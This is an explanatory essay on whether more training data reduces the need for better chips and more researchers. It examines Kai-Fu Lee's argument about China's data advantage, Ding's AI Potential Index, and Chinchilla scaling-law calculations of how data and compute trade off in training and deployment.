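# Does More Training Data Reduce the Importance of Chip Quality and Researcher Numbers in AI Progress?

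## Where does the claim that data outweighs chips and experts come from, and what does it say?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) rests on machine learning, in which developers give a program many examples and let it adjust itself until it does a task well, instead of writing out the rules. The finished program is called a model. Making one takes data (the examples), chips to do the arithmetic, and people who know how to set up the process. Since about 2017, some investors and executives have argued that data matters most, so a company or country with enough of it can manage with weaker chips and fewer top researchers. They were mostly thinking of China, which has a huge online population, and the United States, home to most of the leading researchers and chip companies. Whether they are right depends on how far one input can replace another, since each may be of little use without the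 rest.

*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names hardware, data and algorithms as the building blocks of AI and treats the workforce as something that enables them. Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as text, images, recorded actions or practice tasks. Text is counted in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, normally for training. Chip quality is how much useful computation one chip delivers, given its speed, memory, connections to other chips and energy use. A developer with poor chips can still reach a large total of compute by buying more of them or running them for longer. Researchers supply the model recipe, which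 is everything about training except the data and the amount of compute. Developers often judge the resulting model by its loss, a measure of prediction error, where lower is better.

### The argument from China's data

Researchers had noticed the power of large datasets well before the idea entered geopolitical debate. Alexei Efros, who works on computer vision, found that a fairly simple algorithm could estimate where a photograph was taken if it had a vast collection of pictures to draw on. Researchers at Google then did better with a neural network, a more complex model, but they had also enlarged the dataset. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, Efros reviewed their paper and asked whether a simpler algorithm would do as well with a similarly large dataset, and it did. This is a good test because it changes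 the method while keeping the amount of data similar, but it covers only one task and doesn't address chips.

The best-known version of the claim comes from a December 2017 white paper by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google China, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group. In a passage that Axios' *New paper* quotes, they wrote that a "very good scientist with a ton of data" will beat a "super scientist" who has only a little, and that this is critical to which companies and countries will lead. They called China's advantage in data insurmountable. Their evidence was mostly about phones. GZERO Media (2017) listed the ratios: China had three times as many mobile users as the United States, ordered ten times as much food online and made fifty times the volume of mobile payments. According to Quartz, Lee and Triolo conceded that China lagged in engineering talent and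 in the hardware for robots and self-driving cars. They also expected Baidu, China's main search company, to keep trailing Google in AI, which seems inconsistent with calling China's data advantage insurmountable.

By January 2018 the idea had already reached the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), where a witness called China's population "a major structural advantage". The witness also credited graphics chips with recent progress in AI.

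In the book *AI Superpowers*, Lee turned the claim into a theory of what stage AI had reached. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, describes it as a move from an "Age of Discovery", in which brilliant researchers have the edge, to an "Age of Implementation", in which engineers need only be competent. In this account, the great discovery was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large datasets. Everyone now had it, and the remaining work was to apply it to one business after another. Goodreads' *AI Superpowers Quotes* includes passages that lay out the argument. Success takes computing power, technical talent and a lot of data. Once talent passes a certain threshold, more of it brings diminishing returns. Beyond that point data makes the difference, so an average engineer with far more data can outperform the world's leading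 experts.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a Council on Foreign Relations conversation, Lee said that the United States had ten times as many "super experts" as China, but that there were perhaps a thousand in total, and China had more of the next hundred thousand. Chinese companies had three to four times as many users, and each user produced three to four times as much data, which Lee rounded to a tenfold difference. Lee concluded that the way to improve an AI product was to get more data, not to "hire three brilliant scientists". Lee acknowledged that this argument assumed no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning was coming, which "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead such a breakthrough if it came.

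The claim was also narrower than the slogans suggest. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* reports a talk in which Lee called China "the new OPEC" of data, but also said young engineers would suffice "for most applications". Lee was talking about products that do one thing, such as recognising faces or approving loans, and learn from records of what customers did. General-purpose chatbots, which learn a great deal from public text, came later.

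Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, made a related argument in an interview with the startup investor Y Combinator (2017). Lu said that the means of production was land in farming societies and equipment, along with capital and talent, in industrial ones. In the age of AI, data would become "a primary means of production". He argued that even ten thousand or a million great engineers could not build a system that understands conversation without data for it to learn from. He also said China had a structural advantage because companies there could acquire some kinds of data more easily. Jeffrey Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, a University of Oxford report, credits Lu with the view that data is the ultimate driver of AI. That is a little stronger than what Lu said in the interview. He called data "a" primary means of production, not the only one, and thought that research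 on the level of DeepMind or OpenAI was still some years away in China.

Chips hardly figure in any of this. In one passage of the book, Lee names computing power as a requirement, then moves on to talent and data. In another, he lists data, entrepreneurs, scientists and a friendly government as what it takes to harness AI, without mentioning chips. The claim that data matters more than chips is mostly an inference from the claim that data matters more than everything else. But Ding cites XD Huang, a speech researcher at Microsoft, who had already called graphics chips "the real weapon" and estimated that one speech recognition project would have taken four more years without them.

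### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Preston McAfee, in *Review of AI Superpowers*, illustrates the difference with two machines. A cotton gin is a substitute for skill because it needs a less skilled worker than the ones it replaced. A bulldozer does the work of hundreds of people with shovels, but it is a complement to skill because its driver has to know much more than they did. The bulldozer is also a substitute for shovelling, so asking whether an input "replaces people" makes little sense without saying what the people contribute.

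The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays constant. Substitution is hard when the elasticity is below 1 and easy when it is above 1. Suppose a developer has 100 units of data and 100 units of chips, on a scale where the two count equally, and then loses half the chips. The elasticity determines how much extra data would restore the old performance.

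- If performance depends on the sum of the two, 150 units of data will do. The elasticity is infinite, and economists speak of perfect substitutes.
- If it depends on the product, the developer needs 200 units. The elasticity is 1.
- If it depends on whichever input is scarcer, no amount of data helps. The elasticity is 0.

Elasticities between 0 and 1 behave more like the last case than one might guess. At an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs weighted equally, no finite amount of data can make up for losing half the chips.

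One more unit of chips raises the product by 100 when a developer has 100 units of data, and by 200 when the developer has 200. So data can make up for missing chips, but a developer with more data also gains more from every chip. This matters for Lee's claim because one can accept that data replaces chips and still deny that it makes them less important.

### Three readings of the claim

Lee, Triolo and Lu made several claims that are easy to confuse. One is that data can replace experts, or by extension chips, at equal performance. An example is the average engineer who beats leading experts by having far more data. Testing this claim requires fixing a level of performance and measuring how much extra data makes up for a given loss of talent or computing power. The amount matters because "far more data" might mean twice as much or a thousand times as much, and a company that can easily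 double its dataset may be unable to multiply it by a thousand.

The claim that data lowers the value of having more chips or experts is a separate one. Lee's advice to get data before hiring scientists only compares two purchases, and data could be the better buy today and still make each scientist more productive. Lee also says that talent brings less and less beyond a threshold, but that could be true whether a company has much data or little. To test the claim, we would compare the value of an extra scientist at a company with a huge dataset and at a company with a small one.

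Lu's example of the million engineers suggests, if anything, that data and engineers are complements. The engineers fail because they have no data, so they need data to make their work productive. Lu's own hiring plans fit this reading. Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory was meant to attract world-class researchers, partly by offering computing resources and data they might not find elsewhere. Baidu would probably not have tried to recruit them if it believed its data made them dispensable.

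Finally, data may decide who leads even if it doesn't replace chips or experts. When rivals buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire engineers of similar ability, the one with more data pulls ahead because data is the only difference between them. I think most of Lee's argument is of this kind, because it heavily emphasizes algorithms that everybody shares.

The claim no longer holds once chips or talent are not equally available, or once every rival has enough data. A lead in data becomes a lasting lead in performance only if rivals cannot collect, buy or copy the same data.

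### Ding's index

Ding tried to quantify Lu's position with the AI Potential Index, which gives each country a score from 0 to 100 representing its share of the world's AI capabilities. Ding chose four drivers, found one or more proxies for each, and expressed every proxy as a share of the world total. Ding then averaged the proxies for each driver and averaged the four drivers.

| Driver | Proxies (China, United States, % of world) | China | United States |
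|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (4, 50); funding for makers of reprogrammable chips (7.6, 42.4) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile users (20.0, 5.5) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1, 26.2); presentations at a leading conference (20.5, 48.4) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies (23, 42); investment 2012–2016 (6.6, 43.4); startup funding 2017 (48, 38) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
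| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China leads only in data, by 14.5 points. Its scores on the other three drivers add up to 48.5, compared with 124.6 for the United States, a gap of 76.1. For China to draw level, data would have to count about 5.2 times as much as each of the other drivers (76.1 divided by 14.5), which would make it nearly two thirds of the whole index.

Ding says "over four times", which is true but imprecise. The calculation in the report's footnote multiplies the data score by a factor x and divides the other scores by the same x. The two countries are equal when x is about 2.29, so the weight of data relative to the other scores has increased by a factor of 2.29 squared, or about 5.2. Ding seems to have rounded each factor down to 2 before multiplying.

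A larger problem is that averaging the four scores treats the drivers as perfect substitutes. In an average, a point of data makes up for a missing point of hardware at the same rate, however little hardware is left. Other rules for combining the same scores give different answers.

| How the scores combine | China | United States | Weight on data for China to draw level | Data China would need at equal weights |
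|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ordinary average) | 17 | 33 | 5.2 | 82% of the world's, about 15 times the American share |
| Product (geometric mean) | 15 | 25 | 2.6 | 28 times the American share |
| Weakest score only | 5.8 | 5.5 | Already about level | More data changes nothing |

The weight of 2.6 comes from ratios. The United States leads by a factor of about 8 in hardware, 2.2 in research and 1.6 in the commercial sector, which multiply to 28. China leads by a factor of 3.6 in data, and 3.6 raised to the power 2.6 is about 28. The last column shows that this result is no more favorable to Lu than Ding's figure, although it appears to be. With all drivers weighted equally, China would need 28 times as much data as the United States to offset the American leads, which is more than the world contains if the American share stays at 5.5%.

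The near tie in the bottom row does not support the claim that data outweighs chips and experts either. China's score in that row equals its hardware score, and the American score equals its data score. Better chips would therefore raise China's score, but another billion mobile users would not.

So the index cannot test whether data replaces chips or experts. It can only show how heavily one must weigh data if we assume that it does. Ding called the index a first cut, warned that connections between the drivers "cannot be ignored", and noted that surveyed AI experts had reached no consensus on how much each input matters. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* also treated data as one of six separate categories and put the United States ahead overall.

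The measure of data is also weak. Ding used mobile users after failing to find a figure for the American share of the world's data. The American entry is 416.7 million, well above the country's population, so it must count subscriptions rather than people. The percentages also imply different world totals, with 7.0 billion users from China's 20% and 7.6 billion from the American 5.5%. Using one total for both countries raises the required weight in the averaged index to between 5.4 and 5.9. With the lower total, the American data score rises to about 6.0, enough to reverse the order in the weakest-score version.

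The choice of what to count matters far more than these small corrections, and picking a different app can change which country comes out ahead. Replacing mobile users with Lee's tenfold estimate lowers the weight needed in the product version from 2.6 to about 1.4. Using the fiftyfold gap in mobile payments would put China ahead even at equal weights.

These counts are a poor guide to whether the data are useful for a given model. Ding says a better measure would include the quality of the data, the ability to combine data from different holders, and the data that multinational companies gather abroad. The last of these probably favours the United States, whose internet companies have users almost everywhere except China. McAfee adds that two companies, the owners of WeChat Pay and Alipay, hold most of China's payment records, and that Visa handles transactions on a similar scale. McAfee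 also argues that if Chinese consumers are as unusual as Lee says, their data will be of little use for services elsewhere. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thought the United States probably had an advantage in high-quality training data.

The hardware score has a similar problem in the other direction. Ding counted where companies make chips, not who can use them, and Chinese developers at the time relied on graphics chips from abroad. China's score of 5.8 therefore reflects its dependence on foreign suppliers more than the computing power its developers had.

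Ding also noted that the importance of data might change, because future algorithms may need less data collected beforehand. Ding's example, which came from the policy researcher Helen Toner, was the use of simulations to train robots. A robot that practises in a simulator generates its own training data, which takes computation. A country with good chips could then generate some of the data that a country with many phone users collects.

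## When training one model, does more data reduce the computing power needed?

More data reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but only up to a point. A developer with too little data for the model it is training can need far less compute if it gets more data. Past a certain balance between data and model size, adding data increases the compute needed.

Researchers can estimate this for language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. The best known is the Chinchilla law of 2022. Others have since corrected its constants and found conditions in which the form of the equation is wrong. But it is simple enough to work through by hand, and the corrections have not changed the main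 answer.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should split it between a bigger model and more data. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in one formula:

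L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a language model, loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next (the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text). E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. The experiments determine the constants E, A, B, α and β.

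Compute enters through a second formula, C ≈ 6ND. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token. (*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) cautions that the approximation breaks down when a model reads very long texts at once.)

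A model has to process every token it trains on, so doubling the data for a given model doubles the compute. More data can reduce the compute needed only by allowing a smaller model to reach the same performance.

A scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. As a result, developers were still training most large models on about 300 billion tokens in 2022, even as the models grew. Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team had judged short runs by stopping partway through a schedule meant for long ones, before the rate had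 been fully lowered. This made the short runs look worse than they would have on a schedule of the right length.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher, but divided it differently between model size and data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. A split like Chinchilla's, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, is called compute-optimal. It came to 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb.

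### The corrected constants

The 2022 paper contained a mistake that matters for estimating how much data helps. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a figure in the original paper, then refitted the formula.

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
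| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The original team averaged the errors of their fit instead of adding them up, so their fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The stated uncertainty was another sign of a mistake, because justifying one that small would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The 2022 constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the Chinchilla model and the two other methods in the same paper. The replication's constants imply about 20. The choice of constants can determine whether more data reduces the compute needed. If a developer starts from Chinchilla, doubles the data and shrinks the model until the loss is back where it was, training compute falls by 8% with the 2022 constants but rises by 17% with the replication's.

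The exponents α and β have standard errors of only 0.02, but B is very uncertain (2085 ± 1293). Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were also ambiguous, with three possible readings that differed by up to 15%. All three gave nearly the same constants and a ratio of about 20. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether the formula has the right shape, which more recent work has put in doubt.

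### Trading data for compute at equal performance

With the replication's constants, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.0815 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.0752, so its reducible loss is 0.157 and its total loss is 1.974. To measure how well data replaces compute, we can change the amount of data and calculate the model size that would give the same loss.

Halving the data raises the data term from 0.0752 to 0.0969, so the size term has to fall 27%, to 0.0598. Doubling a model's size cuts its size term by only 21%, so the model has to be about 2.4 times as large. Training a model 2.4 times the size on half as many tokens takes 1.2 times the compute. The same calculation gives the other rows.

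| Training data | Model size needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Less than about 13% (190 billion tokens) | No size is enough | No amount is enough |
| A quarter (0.35 trillion) | 1,040 billion parameters | 3.7 times |
| Half (0.7 trillion) | 170 billion | 1.2 times |
| Chinchilla's (1.4 trillion) | 70 billion | 1 |
| Double (2.8 trillion) | 41 billion, or 42% smaller | 1.2 times |
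| Four times (5.6 trillion) | 28 billion | 1.6 times |

A developer who goes from a quarter of Chinchilla's data to half saves two thirds of the compute. Going from half to the full amount saves another 18%. More data than that saves nothing further, because Chinchilla was already close to the best split between parameters and data. The formula puts the optimum for its compute at 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. The compute needed changes little with the amount of data near the optimum, but rises steeply further away from it.

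Having too little data raises the computing power needed more steeply than having too much. Training on too much data wastes a little computing power, which a developer can always avoid by leaving some of the data unused. But at about 13% of Chinchilla's tokens, the data term alone equals Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model could only match Chinchilla, and with less data no model could. The formula assumes that each token is fresh and seen once, so a developer can lower this limit somewhat by repeating or rewriting its text.

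Gopher shows how much compute more data can save when a model has been trained on too little. Under the same constants, its reducible loss is 0.182. A model with 47 billion parameters, trained on 0.89 trillion tokens, would reach that loss with about half of Gopher's compute. So in 2022, three times the data could have replaced half the chips. That saving was available because developers had been training models that were too large on too little data, and a developer can correct that mistake only once.

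If compute is fixed, a developer who uses four times the tokens can train a model only a quarter of the size, with 17.5 billion parameters. Reducible loss then rises from 0.157 to 0.177. A developer using the best split between model size and data could have reached 0.177 with half the compute.

The row for a quarter of the data is probably too optimistic. It calls for a model with about three parameters per token, and Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with similarly lopsided proportions because their losses were far higher than the formula predicted. Bryant and Liu (2026) explain why this is expected in *Practical Scaling Laws*. In the Chinchilla formula a bigger model is always better, but a model that is very large for its data can overfit, meaning it memorises its examples and gets worse on new text. Bryant and Liu propose a formula with a separate term for overfitting. When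 they refitted it to five published sets of language-model runs, it predicted the runs left out of the fitting better than the Chinchilla formula did. If they are right, compute is an even poorer replacement for missing data than the table suggests.

The third decimal place of the loss is also not very reliable. A difference of 0.02 is about 1% of the total loss. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, refitted the Chinchilla formula to two newer sets of runs. The formula's average error was about 0.8% within the range of the fit, and 2.5% to 5% for larger runs well outside it.

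### How easily model size and data replace each other

The elasticity of substitution summarizes the table in one number. It compares how much the mix of inputs, D/N, changes along a line of equal loss with how much their relative usefulness changes. Relative usefulness is how much one more parameter lowers the loss compared with one more token. If a small change in the mix shifts relative usefulness a lot, the inputs are hard to substitute for each other and the elasticity is low.

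Write a for the size term A/N^α and b for the data term B/D^β. One more parameter lowers the loss by αa/N, and one more token lowers it by βb/D. Their relative usefulness is therefore

R = (αa/N) / (βb/D)

At the compute-optimal split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens require the same extra compute. They must also bring the same benefit, or the developer would shift compute from one to the other, so αa = βb.

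1. Raise N by 1%. To keep the loss constant, lower D by 1%. The ratio D/N falls by 2%.
2. The larger model makes a/N smaller by (1 + α)%, since a falls by α% and N rises by 1%.
3. The smaller dataset makes b/D larger by (1 + β)%, for the same reason.
4. R therefore falls by (2 + α + β)%.

The elasticity is 2/(2 + α + β), which is the same as 1/(1 + the average of α and β). With the replication's exponents, the average is 0.357 and the elasticity is 1/1.357, or about 0.74. Away from the optimum, the formula uses a weighted average instead, but the elasticity stays between 0.73 and 0.74 because α and β are close.

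So model size and data are somewhat harder to substitute for each other than inputs that multiply. As in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of one input can make up for too large a cut in the other. Here, that happens once an input falls to 13% of its original level, compared with half in that example.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, adapted image-recognition models to new tasks under 80 settings and fitted a similar formula with three inputs: data, training steps and model size. The elasticities in their table run from 0.67 to 0.98, which makes the inputs poor substitutes. The expression for the elasticity in their appendix appears to be upside down, because it always gives a value above 1, which would make the inputs easy substitutes. For a task with 500 categories, the table has 0.69 between data and training steps,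 and the derivation above gives the same value when applied to their fitted constants. They found lower elasticities between data and the other inputs for tasks with more categories, which suggests that a surplus of one input helps least on harder problems.

Li and colleagues also point out that a formula of this kind "mechanically keeps each pairwise elasticity between 0 and 1". This is a fair objection to reading too much into the 0.74, because adding two shrinking power terms gives an elasticity below 1 whatever the data. The experiments provide estimates of the exponents and evidence on whether the formula fits.

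Videau and colleagues at Meta provide a more independent check, because they estimated the slopes of the loss directly from 404 published training runs without assuming the Chinchilla formula. They found that data and parameters are complements, meaning that extra parameters helped more when there was more data, and extra data helped more when the model was larger. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much data the model has seen.

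Their own formula keeps the two terms but raises their sum to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla law. On the paper's two main sets of training runs, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most comparisons. On the original Chinchilla runs and a set of models trained on code, k was much closer to 1 and the improvement in accuracy mostly disappeared.

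The power k changes the loss for each combination of model size and data, but combinations with equal loss still have equal loss, so the derivation above still works. It gives an elasticity of about 0.74 for the published runs and 0.60 for Meta's own. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to much smaller models, with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Its exponents are quite different (0.283 and 0.435), but their average is almost the same, and the elasticity is again about 0.74.

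The studies agree far more about the valley having two sides than about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. On the published runs, the best ratios from the Meta and Chinchilla formulas differ about tenfold at one order of magnitude beyond the data. As compute grows, the best ratio falls on one of the two sets of runs and rises on the other. So 20 tokens per parameter is a rough guide that depends on the data and the model recipe, and the bottom of the valley may be some way from where the table shows it.

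### Why more data makes chips more valuable

The comparisons so far have held performance constant. We can test whether data also makes compute less important by giving developers with different amounts of data the same increase in compute and seeing whose performance improves more. The table again uses the replication's constants and assumes that each developer picks the best model size for its data.

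| Data available | Reducible loss with Chinchilla's compute | With 10 times the compute | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 trillion tokens | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.092 |
| As much as it can use | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.069 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.028 for the developer with the least data, by 0.045 for the one with 1.4 trillion tokens and by 0.053 for the one with no data limit. The same chips are therefore more useful to a developer with more data. The starting points differ, so the safer comparison is between the last two rows, where both developers start at 0.157.

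The gap between 0.112 and 0.104 is equivalent to wasting about a third of the compute, because a developer with unlimited data could have reached 0.112 with 6.6 times the original compute instead of ten. At a hundred times the original compute, the waste is about 80%, because 20 times would have done as well with enough data. To avoid the waste at ten times the compute, a developer needs about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly three times what Chinchilla had.

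A developer with Chinchilla's compute gains nothing in training from having 4 trillion tokens rather than 1.4 trillion, because it would need more chips to make good use of the extra data.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a data-rich company or country needs less computing power. Developers with plenty of data have the most reason to buy chips, though those short of data can use more chips to compensate, within limits.

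### Small models trained on extra data

Extra data does save chips in one important case, which is running the finished model. The calculations above count only the compute for training. Running a model takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so the compute per token depends on the model's size and not on how much data it was trained on. A small model trained on more data therefore needs less compute to run, although it takes more to train.

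*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) put this into the Chinchilla formula and concluded that developers who expect about a billion requests should train smaller models on more data than the original formula implies. The table below applies the same method, using the replication's constants, to four models with the same loss as Chinchilla. The last is trained on 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times the usual ratio.

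| Model and training data | Training only | Plus 1 trillion tokens of use | Plus 10 trillion | Plus 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 41 billion, 2.8 trillion | 6.9 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 88 |
| 28 billion, 5.6 trillion | 9.6 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 67 |
| 23 billion, 9.4 trillion | 13.2 | 13.7 | 17.9 | 60 |

*Compute in units of 10^23 operations.*

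If a model will be used little, the compute-optimal split requires the least total compute. The model trained on twice the data requires less after about 1.7 trillion tokens of use, or a billion requests of 1,700 tokens each. At 100 trillion tokens, the smallest of the four models requires less than half as much total compute as the 70-billion-parameter model, although training it took more than twice as much.

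Developers call this overtraining, though the term doesn't mean the model is flawed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for lowering the training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers go far beyond it on purpose. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that among models anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters (those a model uses for a given token) grew by a factor of 3.1 per year from 2022 to 2025. By August 2025, recent models had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Qwen2-72B, a well-known 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 96 tokens per parameter in Epoch AI's dataset.

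The reasons for training small models on a great deal of data have grown stronger. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) calls the cost of running large models the dominant expense of deploying them. Many systems now also attempt the same problem several times and keep the best answer, which multiplies the computing power each use needs. When *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) accounted for these repeated attempts, the best choice moved even further towards small models trained on a great deal of data. Researchers also estimated in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them.

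So a developer with plenty of data can serve more users with the same chips. This is probably the best argument for treating data as a substitute for computing power in a single model. But according to the formula, even with endless data, the smallest model that can match Chinchilla has about 11 billion parameters, so the computing power needed for each use can fall by a factor of 6.5 at most. The benefit of extra tokens may also be smaller than the table implies. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some with as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving. But they also found that fitting a formula only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters leads to overestimates of the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios.

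If a developer's main problem is a shortage of chips for training, overtraining makes it worse. It uses more compute during training, and saves at least that much later if enough people use the model.

### What the formula leaves out

D counts tokens regardless of their content, so a page of a textbook and a page of advertising with the same number of tokens have the same effect in the formula. In their survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe how training collections contain a lot of redundant material, and how careful selection can get more learning out of fewer tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the best split has fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality. Bryant and Liu add that the constants of any such law hold only for one source of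 data and one model recipe. A developer with better data would need a new table, and might reach Chinchilla's loss with less of both inputs.

The formula also applies only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets scores for the results. In the version Schmidt and colleagues describe, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their rankings, and its scores guide the training. The model produces many of its own examples, so a developer with more chips can generate more data. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to generate these examples, and D no longer stands for data the developer had to collect beforehand.

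Finally, loss is an imperfect measure of how useful a model is. Loss and usefulness usually improve together, as they did for Chinchilla, but *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) notes in passing that the relationship between pretraining loss and later performance in language models is complex. One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and some skills affect very few of them. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a difficult mathematics problem, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002, about a hundredth of the difference between 0.157 and 0.177. A small set of the right examples could therefore give a model a valuable skill while barely changing its loss.

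## If the supply of data is fixed, how far can extra computing power replace it?

The calculations above let the developer choose how much data to use, but in practice the supply of text grows much more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. Under the compute-optimal split, a developer with four times the compute wants about twice as much text, so demand for text roughly doubles each year.

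A developer that has run out of new text can still use extra compute to train on the same text several times, train a larger model on it, rewrite it in other words, or train several models and average their predictions. In small experiments, these methods matched the results of training on roughly five times as much data. For models as large as Chinchilla, the best available estimate, which is an extrapolation, is that repeating the data is equivalent to having only about 50% more of it.

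### Repeated passes and overfitting

An epoch, or pass, is one complete run through the training data. A second pass is useful because a model learns only a little from each token the first time. The model learns less from each further pass, and eventually it starts to memorise the text and overfit.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeating training data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). According to the summary in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), repeated text is nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value decays. The 2023 scaling law predicts that loss keeps falling with every pass, however slowly, but Kim's team found that it eventually rises. They note that Muennighoff's team knew of the discrepancy and excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the law.

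### One larger model or many averaged models

Kim and colleagues at Stanford limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They first tried the standard recipe of making more passes over the data and using bigger models. For a model with 300 million parameters, extra passes lowered the loss for a while and then raised it. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The lowest loss the standard recipe reached was 3.75.

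The first remedy was stronger weight decay. This setting shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to memorise single passages. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each size, bigger models were better again, and the loss followed a simple curve (N in billions of parameters):

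L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model. At 1.4 billion parameters, the curve is within 0.04 of that limit, so a model ten times larger would lower the loss by only about 0.03.

Averaging the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, did better. The team trained each model separately on the same text, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. Kim's team explains this with an earlier theory: text offers many overlapping clues to the next word, a single model tends to rely on some of them, and models trained separately rely on different ones.

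| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 times |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 | |
| The same, with settings tuned for averaging | 3.27 | |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The tuned members make more passes with less weight decay, so each memorises more, but their errors differ and partly cancel out.

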